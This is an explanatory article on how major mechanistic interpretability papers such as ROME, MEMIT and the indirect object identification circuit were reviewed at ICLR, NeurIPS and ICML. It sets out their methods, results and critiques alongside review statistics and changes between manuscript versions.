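# How Landmark Mechanistic Interpretability Papers Fared in Review at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML

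## How main-track review works and which papers are examined

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out its internal computations. Its researchers came to formal peer review late. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and that some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers nevertheless submitted several of the field's best-known papers to large general machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

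In computer science, a conference paper often carries more weight than a journal article. Papers in the main track, a conference's principal programme of fully reviewed papers, carry much more weight than those in the workshops that run beside it. The same work can appear in both. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of one small language model, appeared at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop and then in the main track of ICLR 2023.

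### Circuits, model edits, grokking and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits with activation patching. They run the model on one input, replace an internal activation with the one from a run on another input, and measure how much the output changes. They then check the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* has 28 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set out to automate part of the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

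A model edit directly changes a model's weights so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen fact, such as which city a landmark is in. The editor has to find where in the network to intervene and leave other facts unchanged. Kevin Meng and colleagues published the best-known editing method, ROME, in 2022. It uses activation patching, which they called "causal tracing", to decide where to edit.

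Grokking is sudden generalisation to unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. A small network learning addition modulo a fixed number may answer every training example correctly but fail on new sums. After much more training on the same examples, its accuracy on new sums climbs steeply. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks that behave this way.

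A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It maps an activation vector x to a long, mostly zero vector f, then maps f back to an approximation x̂. Training penalises the error ‖x − x̂‖² and, directly or indirectly, the number of active entries in f. Each entry is called a latent, or a feature if it has a readable meaning. Researchers use the method because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and they hope latents will do so less often. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to language models in a paper at ICLR 2024.

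### From submission to camera-ready version

Authors submit papers anonymously. At ICLR, three to five reviewers each write a report and give scores, and NeurIPS and ICML work in much the same way. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) set out separate marks for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall score from 1 to 6. ICLR used the values 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, while ICML had five grades from "reject" to "strong accept" in 2025. Scores from different conferences are not comparable, because a 6 was the top mark at NeurIPS 2025 but a borderline one at ICLR 2025.

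Authors then reply to the reviews in a written rebuttal, and a discussion follows in which reviewers may change their scores. ICLR lets authors upload a revised manuscript during this period. ICML does not, according to its *Peer Review FAQ* (2025), so its authors can promise a change but cannot show it in the paper. This matters for papers whose main fault is overclaiming, because fixing that fault means rewording the paper.

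An area chair, a senior reviewer in charge of the paper, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision in a meta-review. A senior area chair and the programme chairs oversee the process, and none of them has to follow the scores. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs describe accepting papers that an area chair had defended against the reviewers, and rejecting highly rated ones after an area chair had found a serious flaw. They also noticed reviewers who raised their scores to end an argument with the authors and then stayed silent or critical in private. At ICLR 2023, one accepted paper averaged 4.00 and one rejected paper averaged 7.20, according to the *Venue Summary* from Paper Copilot, a site that compiles review statistics. Accepted papers still scored much higher overall, with a mean of 6.59 compared with 4.63 for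 rejected papers.

If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare the final text, called the camera-ready version. They can still change the title and abstract at this stage.

In a post on its submission policies for 2027, ICLR says reviewers judge papers on correctness and significance. Correctness means whether the main claims come with convincing evidence, which the organisers regard as mostly objective. They call significance "entirely subjective" and a matter of a research community's taste. A paper from a community with its own taste in problems is therefore especially vulnerable when reviewers judge its significance.

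### What each conference makes public

ICLR publishes the reviews, author replies and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. At the end of the process it also reveals who wrote each paper, and it says it has done so since its experiment with open review began.

NeurIPS is more selective about which reviews it publishes. Under its 2025 guidelines, reviews, meta-reviews and discussions become public for accepted papers, but for rejected papers only if the authors choose to release them. NeurIPS (2026) repeats the rule in the guidelines for its Evaluations & Datasets track. ICML began releasing reviews in 2025 under the same rule.

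Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* counts 12,107 submissions and 3,260 acceptances, but lists only 162 of the rejected papers. Accepted papers therefore make up about 95% of the submissions with public ratings, although the conference accepted only about 27% of all submissions. Paper Copilot warns that its NeurIPS figures for rejected papers cover only opted-in papers.

ICLR keeps a permanent public record of failed submissions, while NeurIPS and ICML usually do not. If NeurIPS rejected a paper and ICLR later accepted it, the paper appears to have succeeded at its first attempt unless its authors say otherwise. Authors who disclose a rejection presumably differ from those who don't, since they may think the decision was unjust or have since seen the paper do well. Any comparison of how harshly the three conferences treated interpretability papers will make ICLR look harshest because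 its failed submissions are visible.

Even ICLR's record is incomplete, because a reviewer's changed score overwrites the old one on OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews. Readers therefore often can't see how scores changed, although earlier versions of the manuscript stay available.

The remaining sources are authors' accounts and dated versions of a paper. Authors' accounts can reveal a rejection that isn't public, but they come from interested parties. A difference between two versions shows that the framing changed, but a reviewer may not have caused the change, since authors also revise on their own or on the advice of colleagues.

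### Acceptance rates

More of the papers examined here come from ICLR 2023 than from any other single year's conference before sparse autoencoders became popular. ICLR 2023 received 4,955 submissions and accepted 1,575, or 31.8%. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview* lists 1,204 of these as posters, 280 as "notable top 25%" and 91 as "notable top 5%". The percentages in the tier names are roughly shares of accepted papers, and the two upper tiers made up 5.7% and 1.8% of all submissions. Other years and conferences mostly call the tiers poster, spotlight and oral, from lowest to highest.

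ICLR's acceptance rate changed little over the next two years, at 30.81% in 2024 and 31.75% in 2025. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs report accepting 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%, which they call on par with previous years. If those years include 2022 and 2023, the NeurIPS papers examined here had about a one in four chance of acceptance.

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports 5,355 acceptances, a rate of 27.4%. That rate is a share of all 19,525 valid submissions, including those that authors withdrew or that the chairs rejected without full review. Of the 13,763 submissions that received a final decision, ICLR accepted 38.9%. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 41%, so ICLR became more selective, but by less than the headline rates suggest.

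The ICLR 2026 scores are also unusual. Midway through the discussion, a user exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organisers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value and assigned new area chairs.

### What predicts a change of score

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how much a rebuttal can achieve. It compares initial and final scores for about 73,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, using initial scores saved before reviewers could overwrite them.

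Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They raised 17% and 23%, and lowered about 1% in each year. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which moves a reviewer from leaning against a paper to leaning towards it. Because a paper has about four reviews, the share of papers affected is much larger than the share of reviews. *Paper Copilot* (2025) reports that the overall rating changed for 54.8% of ICLR 2025 papers. ICLR accepted 57.6% of papers whose average rose in 2024 and 55.7% in 2025, compared with 12.4% and 7.8% of papers whose average did not change.

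Kargaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to see which features were associated with reviewers raising, lowering or keeping their scores. The strongest was the reviewer's own first score, with a coefficient of −1.01 for a rise, meaning that reviewers who started higher were less likely to raise their scores. The mean score of the other reviewers came second, at +0.55. For a fall, both signs reverse, to +0.92 and −0.56. Reviewers therefore tended to move towards their colleagues' scores. Disagreement among a paper's reviewers shrank by 9–10% overall, and by 41% and 48% among papers that became orals.

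The content of the rebuttal had a weaker association. Clarification backed by evidence had a coefficient of +0.23 for a rise in score, and a vague defence had one of −0.29, but these estimates varied considerably between runs and depend on how a language model labelled the replies. The model as a whole was a modest predictor, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.51, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

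A reviewer who starts at 3 has more room to move up than one who starts at 8, which explains part of the first coefficient without any social influence. The data also can't show whether reviewers deferred to colleagues or found the same rebuttal convincing. Kargaran and colleagues present the results as correlations. Their estimate that about 20% of accepted papers benefited from raised scores is also indirect, because it uses a paper's rank by average score as a stand-in for acceptance.

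Older figures vary by venue. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites studies in which 43% of ICML 2020 reviewers updated their reviews after the rebuttal, while only 13% of scores changed at ACL 2018, a computational linguistics conference. For a single paper, the reason a reviewer gives for changing their assessment is better evidence than the fact that it changed.

### Which papers count as mechanistic interpretability

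Which mechanistic interpretability paper came first depends on how the field is defined, and the definition is disputed. Neel Nanda calls the grokking paper the "joint first mech interp paper at a top ML conference" in a self-review beneath the blog post that preceded it, Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). The other joint first paper is *Interpretability in the Wild*, also at ICLR 2023. But ROME had appeared at NeurIPS some months earlier, and it too intervened on a language model's internals to find out what they do.

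Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network linking input to output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers research from the community that grew up around Chris Olah's circuits posts and the AI safety movement. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research on AI.

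The "joint first" claim looks wrong in either technical sense, because ROME and older work also qualify. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. Geiger's line of research, causal abstraction, tests whether a simpler causal model faithfully summarizes a network, which is close to what a circuit paper claims. The claim does hold in the narrow cultural sense, though Saphra and Wiegreffe point out an awkward result: in his own guide to the field, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but classed ROME as something else.

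A stricter definition of the term supports Nanda's claim better than community membership does. Some researchers want to reserve the term for explanations that follow the whole causal path from input to output. ROME locates one important step on such a path, while the two ICLR papers each tried to account for an entire computation. Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery* also distinguishes earlier work, which probed or patched parts of a model, from the papers on complete circuits that began to appear in 2022. It is therefore defensible to call the two ICLR papers the joint first to reverse-engineer a whole behaviour, but Nanda's claim was broader. Usage has since broadened too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses ROME's causal tracing as its example of a mechanistic analysis, and adds that such an analysis may capture one pathway and miss others.

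### The cases

ROME and Othello-GPT both count as cases under the technical senses of the word. Othello-GPT is a small GPT-style model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers who trained it found that it had formed an internal, apparently nonlinear representation of the board, and that they could control its predictions by altering that representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later reported that the model did contain a linear representation of the board.

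At ICLR 2025, two sparse autoencoder papers became orals, while reviewers disagreed about others. The table omits some of the field's most influential work because it never went to a main track. A paper's tier doesn't determine how it is presented. For example, ICLR's site lists the grokking paper as both "top 25%" and an oral presentation, and Nanda calls it a spotlight.

| Paper | Conference | Year | Decision or tier |
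|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | NeurIPS | 2022 | Accepted |
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | ICLR | 2023 | Accepted |
| Nanda and colleagues on grokking | ICLR | 2023 | Notable top 25% |
| Othello-GPT | ICLR | 2023 | Notable top 5% (oral) |
| Conmy and colleagues on automated circuit discovery | NeurIPS | 2023 | Spotlight |
| Cunningham and colleagues on sparse autoencoders | ICLR | 2024 | Accepted |
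| Two further papers on sparse autoencoders | ICLR | 2025 | Oral |

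## Editing facts in GPT: ROME at NeurIPS 2022

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) came out of an attempt to find where a language model stores its facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name. They then tested this by editing one of those MLPs.

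### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
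3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the effect is large, that activation alone carries enough information to restore much of the lost probability. In an example with a nearly identical prompt from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

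Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the mean probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, and this effect was the new discovery. Activations in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

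At that site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The MLP evidence therefore points to a stretch of about a fifth of the network's depth, not to any particular layer.

A further experiment held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring other activations. Restoring activations in the lowest layers stopped helping, which suggests that those activations work through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs contribute to recall on average, but individual facts followed the pattern less consistently. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last one.

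From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing a fact may not reveal a single best layer for editing it.

### The rank-one edit

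An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into an output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a key-value store, in which the key k identifies a subject and the value v encodes facts about that subject.

Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training has left W as the least-squares solution of WK ≈ V. To add a new pair k′ and v′, the editor looks for a matrix Ŵ that solves this problem:

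minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk′ = v′

The constraint forces the new fact in, while the quantity to be minimised measures damage to the old ones. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk′ᵀ. The original matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives the update:

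Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the value the layer currently returns. The term added to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k′)ᵀk, so the output barely changes when that number is near zero. Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the key vectors the model produces on Wikipedia text.

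The editor still has to choose k′ and v′. Suppose the edit should make the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key k′ is the average key at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over 50 short random passages that each precede the name. An optimiser then searches for a value v′ that makes the model answer "Paris" when v′ replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing. The weights change only when the editor applies the formula.

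### Results against other editors

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, an existing question-answering benchmark. ROME made 99.8% of the edits successfully, and 88.1% also held when the question was paraphrased. MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, did better on paraphrases, reaching 99.3% when trained on zsRE data. The benchmark also checks for side effects by testing an unrelated fact drawn from a very large pool. Meng and colleagues considered this check too easy, since an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects.

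They therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one, and the paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The dataset also has prompts about nearby subjects that share the original answer. If an edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in, its answer for Marseille should still be France. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the true answer remains more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

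These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, in percent except for the overall score:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
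| Knowledge Editor trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Knowledge Neurons finds individual neurons associated with a fact and changes their weights, while Knowledge Editor and MEND train a second network to predict the change. Several methods match ROME on efficacy, and MEND trained on CounterFact slightly beats it on paraphrases. ROME leads overall because its edits have less effect on the model's outputs about nearby subjects. On the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters), ROME scored 91.5 overall, and the next best method scored 68.7.

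The authors designed the test on which their method won, but the failure it exposes is real. When they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the models edited with MEND and Knowledge Editor also assigned medicine to Robert Millikan, another physicist. ROME did not change the model's description of Millikan. In a small human evaluation, fifteen volunteers compared ROME with constrained fine-tuning on 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic measures had not detected.

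Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around the 18th layer, inside the region that causal tracing had identified. They took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". Later research questioned this agreement between tracing and editing.

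### What changed between versions

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Meng and colleagues as a poster. Comparing the paper's versions gives some idea of how its argument developed around the time of review.

The preprint of February 2022 had a different title, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, which Hase and colleagues still used in their reference list. Meng and colleagues explain the idea behind that title on the project's website, where they begin with the claim that "knowing differs from saying", because knowing a fact, unlike learning words by rote, lets someone use it across contexts. In the published introduction, they don't draw this distinction and ask where a model stores its facts. "Associations", which replaced "Knowledge" in the title, is a more modest word, since a model can associate the Space Needle with Seattle without knowing anything in a philosophically demanding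 sense.

The NeurIPS reviewers probably didn't prompt the new title. The abstract on the conference's website already refers to "factual associations" and says the code is in the supplementary material, as an anonymous submission would. An earlier manuscript of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) has the same abstract except for the statement about the code. It is therefore probably close to what the reviewers read, and its differences from the published paper are the most informative ones.

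In the manuscript, Meng and colleagues describe an experiment as confirming that late attention layers choose the specific word while MLPs store the facts, which is the distinction between saying and knowing. In the published paper, they report only that editing late attention layers leads to regurgitation, meaning that the model repeats the new answer without applying it more widely. They also changed "hypothesize" to "conjecture" when suggesting that a fact could be stored equally well in any middle MLP.

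Both versions compare ROME with the same rival editors, but the later one adds the overall score and the human evaluation, including its unfavourable result on fluency. ROME's figures also changed slightly. On GPT-J, the average margin by which the false answer beat the true one after an edit rose from 95.9 to 99.4 percentage points.

The limitations section grew the most. The manuscript already stated that the study didn't cover logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and that an edited model will invent plausible but false details. The published version adds that ROME edits one fact at a time and is meant to help researchers understand how models store knowledge, not to be a practical tool for large-scale use. It also adds that edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.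 Reviewers often ask for changes like these, but the texts don't show whether anyone asked for them here.

### What an editing method offered reviewers

In their conference slides, Meng and colleagues divided the work into three questions about facts in a language model: "Can we locate it?", "Can we change it?" and "Can we measure it?". Causal tracing addresses the first, ROME the second and CounterFact the third. If the paper had included only causal tracing, reviewers would have had to accept both that the tracing was sound and that the location of a fact was worth knowing, and their view of its significance would have depended heavily on taste.

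A method for editing facts in a model is useful even to people with no interest in mechanisms, because facts go out of date and models get them wrong. It can also be compared with other editing methods, so a reviewer who doubts that a fact has a location can still see that ROME's score of 89.2 is better than a competing method's 66.9. The benchmark is a separate contribution that other researchers can use even if they reject the theory. The drawback is that good editing scores can make the explanation look better supported than it is.

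The next paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), was much more plainly about a tool. It introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts into a model at once, and demonstrated it on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. MEMIT computes the change needed for a whole batch of facts and spreads it over several MLP layers, which are layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J according to the project's website. The abstract presents the purpose as replacing obsolete information and adding specialised knowledge, and makes no claim about where facts are stored.

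ICLR 2023 put MEMIT in its "notable top 25%" tier, a step above ROME's poster. Meng and colleagues also strengthened their main claim about how far MEMIT exceeds earlier work, from "an order of magnitude" in the abstract on ICLR's website to "orders of magnitude" in the published paper.

MEMIT's higher tier is only weak evidence that reviewers reward a useful method, because the two papers went to different conferences and MEMIT may have been the stronger paper. Papers without a competitive tool also did well at ICLR that year. The grokking paper reached the same tier as MEMIT, and Othello-GPT reached a higher one. An editing method may have made ROME easier to accept, but reviewers did not generally require one.

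### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that connects the two halves of the ROME paper, which is that if causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing results using averages over many facts. Those averages can agree even if tracing gives no guidance on where to edit any particular fact, so Hase and colleagues compared the results fact by fact.

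They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They also measured how much of the true answer's lost probability returned when they restored MLP outputs in a five-layer window around the same layer. Many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

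The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing to the layer's explanatory power.

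ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% presumably reflects ROME's poor performance at layer 28. However, the result also held for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and a different localisation method. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Across all the methods and tasks, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left plenty of variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

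Hase and colleagues designed some of those tasks to test whether a connection would appear under other kinds of editing, because inserting a false fact might not depend on where the true one is stored. They tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and changing the answer to the one the model gave under noise. In a fourth variant, they trained the model to give the true answer when the subject was noisy, which closely imitates causal tracing. They found a clear positive relationship only in this variant, with fine-tuning, and it explained just an additional 3% of the variance. Always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

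Their explanation is that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is close to the ROME paper's conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. That conjecture predicted that tracing would not distinguish among the middle layers, but not that edits would succeed at almost all the other layers too. The way ROME chooses v′ helps explain this success, because the optimiser searches for any output that produces the new answer, whether or not the layer held the old one.

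Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. They thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them.

This defence protects causal tracing but weakens part of the ROME paper's argument. Meng and colleagues had used successful edits as further evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and edits are not evidence of that if the two questions are separate. The tracing results and ROME's performance as an editor are unaffected. The abstract of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* raises the same problem for interpretability more widely, and proposes judging a location by the best possible edit there.

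It is unclear whether ROME's reviewers noticed the gap. The fact-by-fact comparison required no new technique, but neither the manuscript nor the published paper includes it, and the expanded limitations don't mention it. A reviewer may have raised it anyway, since authors can answer a point in the rebuttal without changing the text. NeurIPS 2023 accepted the critique by Hase and colleagues as a spotlight, one tier above ROME, although the critique offered no new editing method and its main result was negative.

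## The indirect object identification circuit at ICLR 2023

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and four colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered an explanation of one behaviour in GPT-2 small and three tests they had devised for judging it. Unlike ROME, the paper had no editing method that reviewers could compare with rivals, so its case depended heavily on how it defined the behaviour and measured success. A reviewer at ICLR 2023 objected to both.

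### The task

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang's team called this task indirect object identification (IOI). John is the subject (S), and his name appears at positions S1 and S2. Mary is the indirect object (IO). The model makes its prediction at the last word of the prompt, the END position.

The team proposed that the model carries out a simple algorithm:

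1. Find all the names so far: John, Mary, John.
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once, which leaves Mary.
3. Output the remaining name.

The test sentences came from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", and from versions of those templates with the first two names swapped. The names came from a list of 100 English first names.

Their main measure was the logit difference. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Mary's logit minus John's measures how much more probable the model makes Mary than John, and a difference of zero means the two are equally probable. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject in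 99.3% of the sentences, but it gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. Much of the remaining probability presumably went to words that aren't names, since "gave a drink to" can also continue with "the" or "his".

### Tracing the circuit backwards

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position, a head compares that position's query vector with the key vectors of the same and earlier positions. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position and the more of that position's value vector it copies. An early head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

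Ordinary activation patching can't distinguish these routes. It changes one head's output and lets the change spread through everything downstream, so a large effect may pass through several other heads on the way. Wang's team introduced path patching to isolate the direct route from one head to a chosen receiver, which can be the model's final output or another head's queries, keys or values:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names in place of the originals. Save the activations from both runs.
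2. Run the IOI sentence again, giving the sending head its output from the copy. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, recompute the MLPs, and save what the receiver would now contain.
3. Run the IOI sentence a final time with the receiver set to that saved value, and let everything after it run normally.

The resulting fall in logit difference measures how much the direct route matters. No name repeats in the three-name copy, so its activations carry no information about which name to choose.

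The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They sorted the heads they found into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record at each position which token came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect at S2 that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
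| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over if the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the Name Movers. At END, an average of 59% of their attention went to the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, the team simulated a head that attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

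Path patching into the Name Movers' queries then revealed the S-Inhibition Heads, which pass on two signals about John: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. The team separated the signals by patching in activations from sentences where one or both were wrong. If each signal counts as +1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal as 0 when it concerns an unrelated name, the logit difference comes to roughly

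2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

with a mean error of 7% of the normal value. Position mattered more than twice as much as identity. When both signals were reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred John almost as strongly as it normally prefers Mary.

When the team knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. The team kept the eight backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, and called that choice arbitrary.

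The explanation covers only attention heads. The MLPs stayed in place throughout, and the model can't do the task without them. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit on its own, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, and the result depends heavily on which sentences are used for that average. In an earlier version of the work, they averaged over IOI sentences and found that knocking out the duplicate-detecting heads made little difference. That average removed the information about which name was repeated, but kept the information that a name was repeated. They then averaged over the three-name sentences instead, which contain no repetition.

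Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when circuit C runs alone, and F(M) the mean for the whole model. Faithfulness is then the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

and a smaller gap is better. The circuit's was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the researchers reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough for the task. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful, although an explanation that mentioned only that one would miss half the mechanism. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and requires

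|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every possible K within the circuit. There are too many sets to try them all. The team first tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched greedily, building up sets one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The worst gap was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire logit difference. By the team's own definition, the circuit was incomplete, and they acknowledged that it had failed the hardest tests.

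Minimality checks for unnecessary parts. For each head v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. With the other three S-Inhibition Heads gone, for example, removing the head numbered 7.9 cuts the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Removing one of the backup heads, 9.0, only moves it from 0.45 to 0.41, which is about 1% of the model's normal value. Every head reached at least 1%. That is a lenient standard, because the researchers could choose a different K for each head to bring out its effect.

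They also compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which omitted all the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so judging by faithfulness alone would favor the circuit with half the heads. Random and class-by-class removals showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

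### Changes made before the reviews arrived

The NeurIPS workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit of 28 heads and a task "that requires logical reasoning". The preprint of 1 November 2022 describes a circuit of 26 heads and omits the phrase about logical reasoning. It also no longer lists "projections" beside causal interventions as a main method of discovery, and it describes the work as "pointing toward", rather than "opening", opportunities to study larger models.

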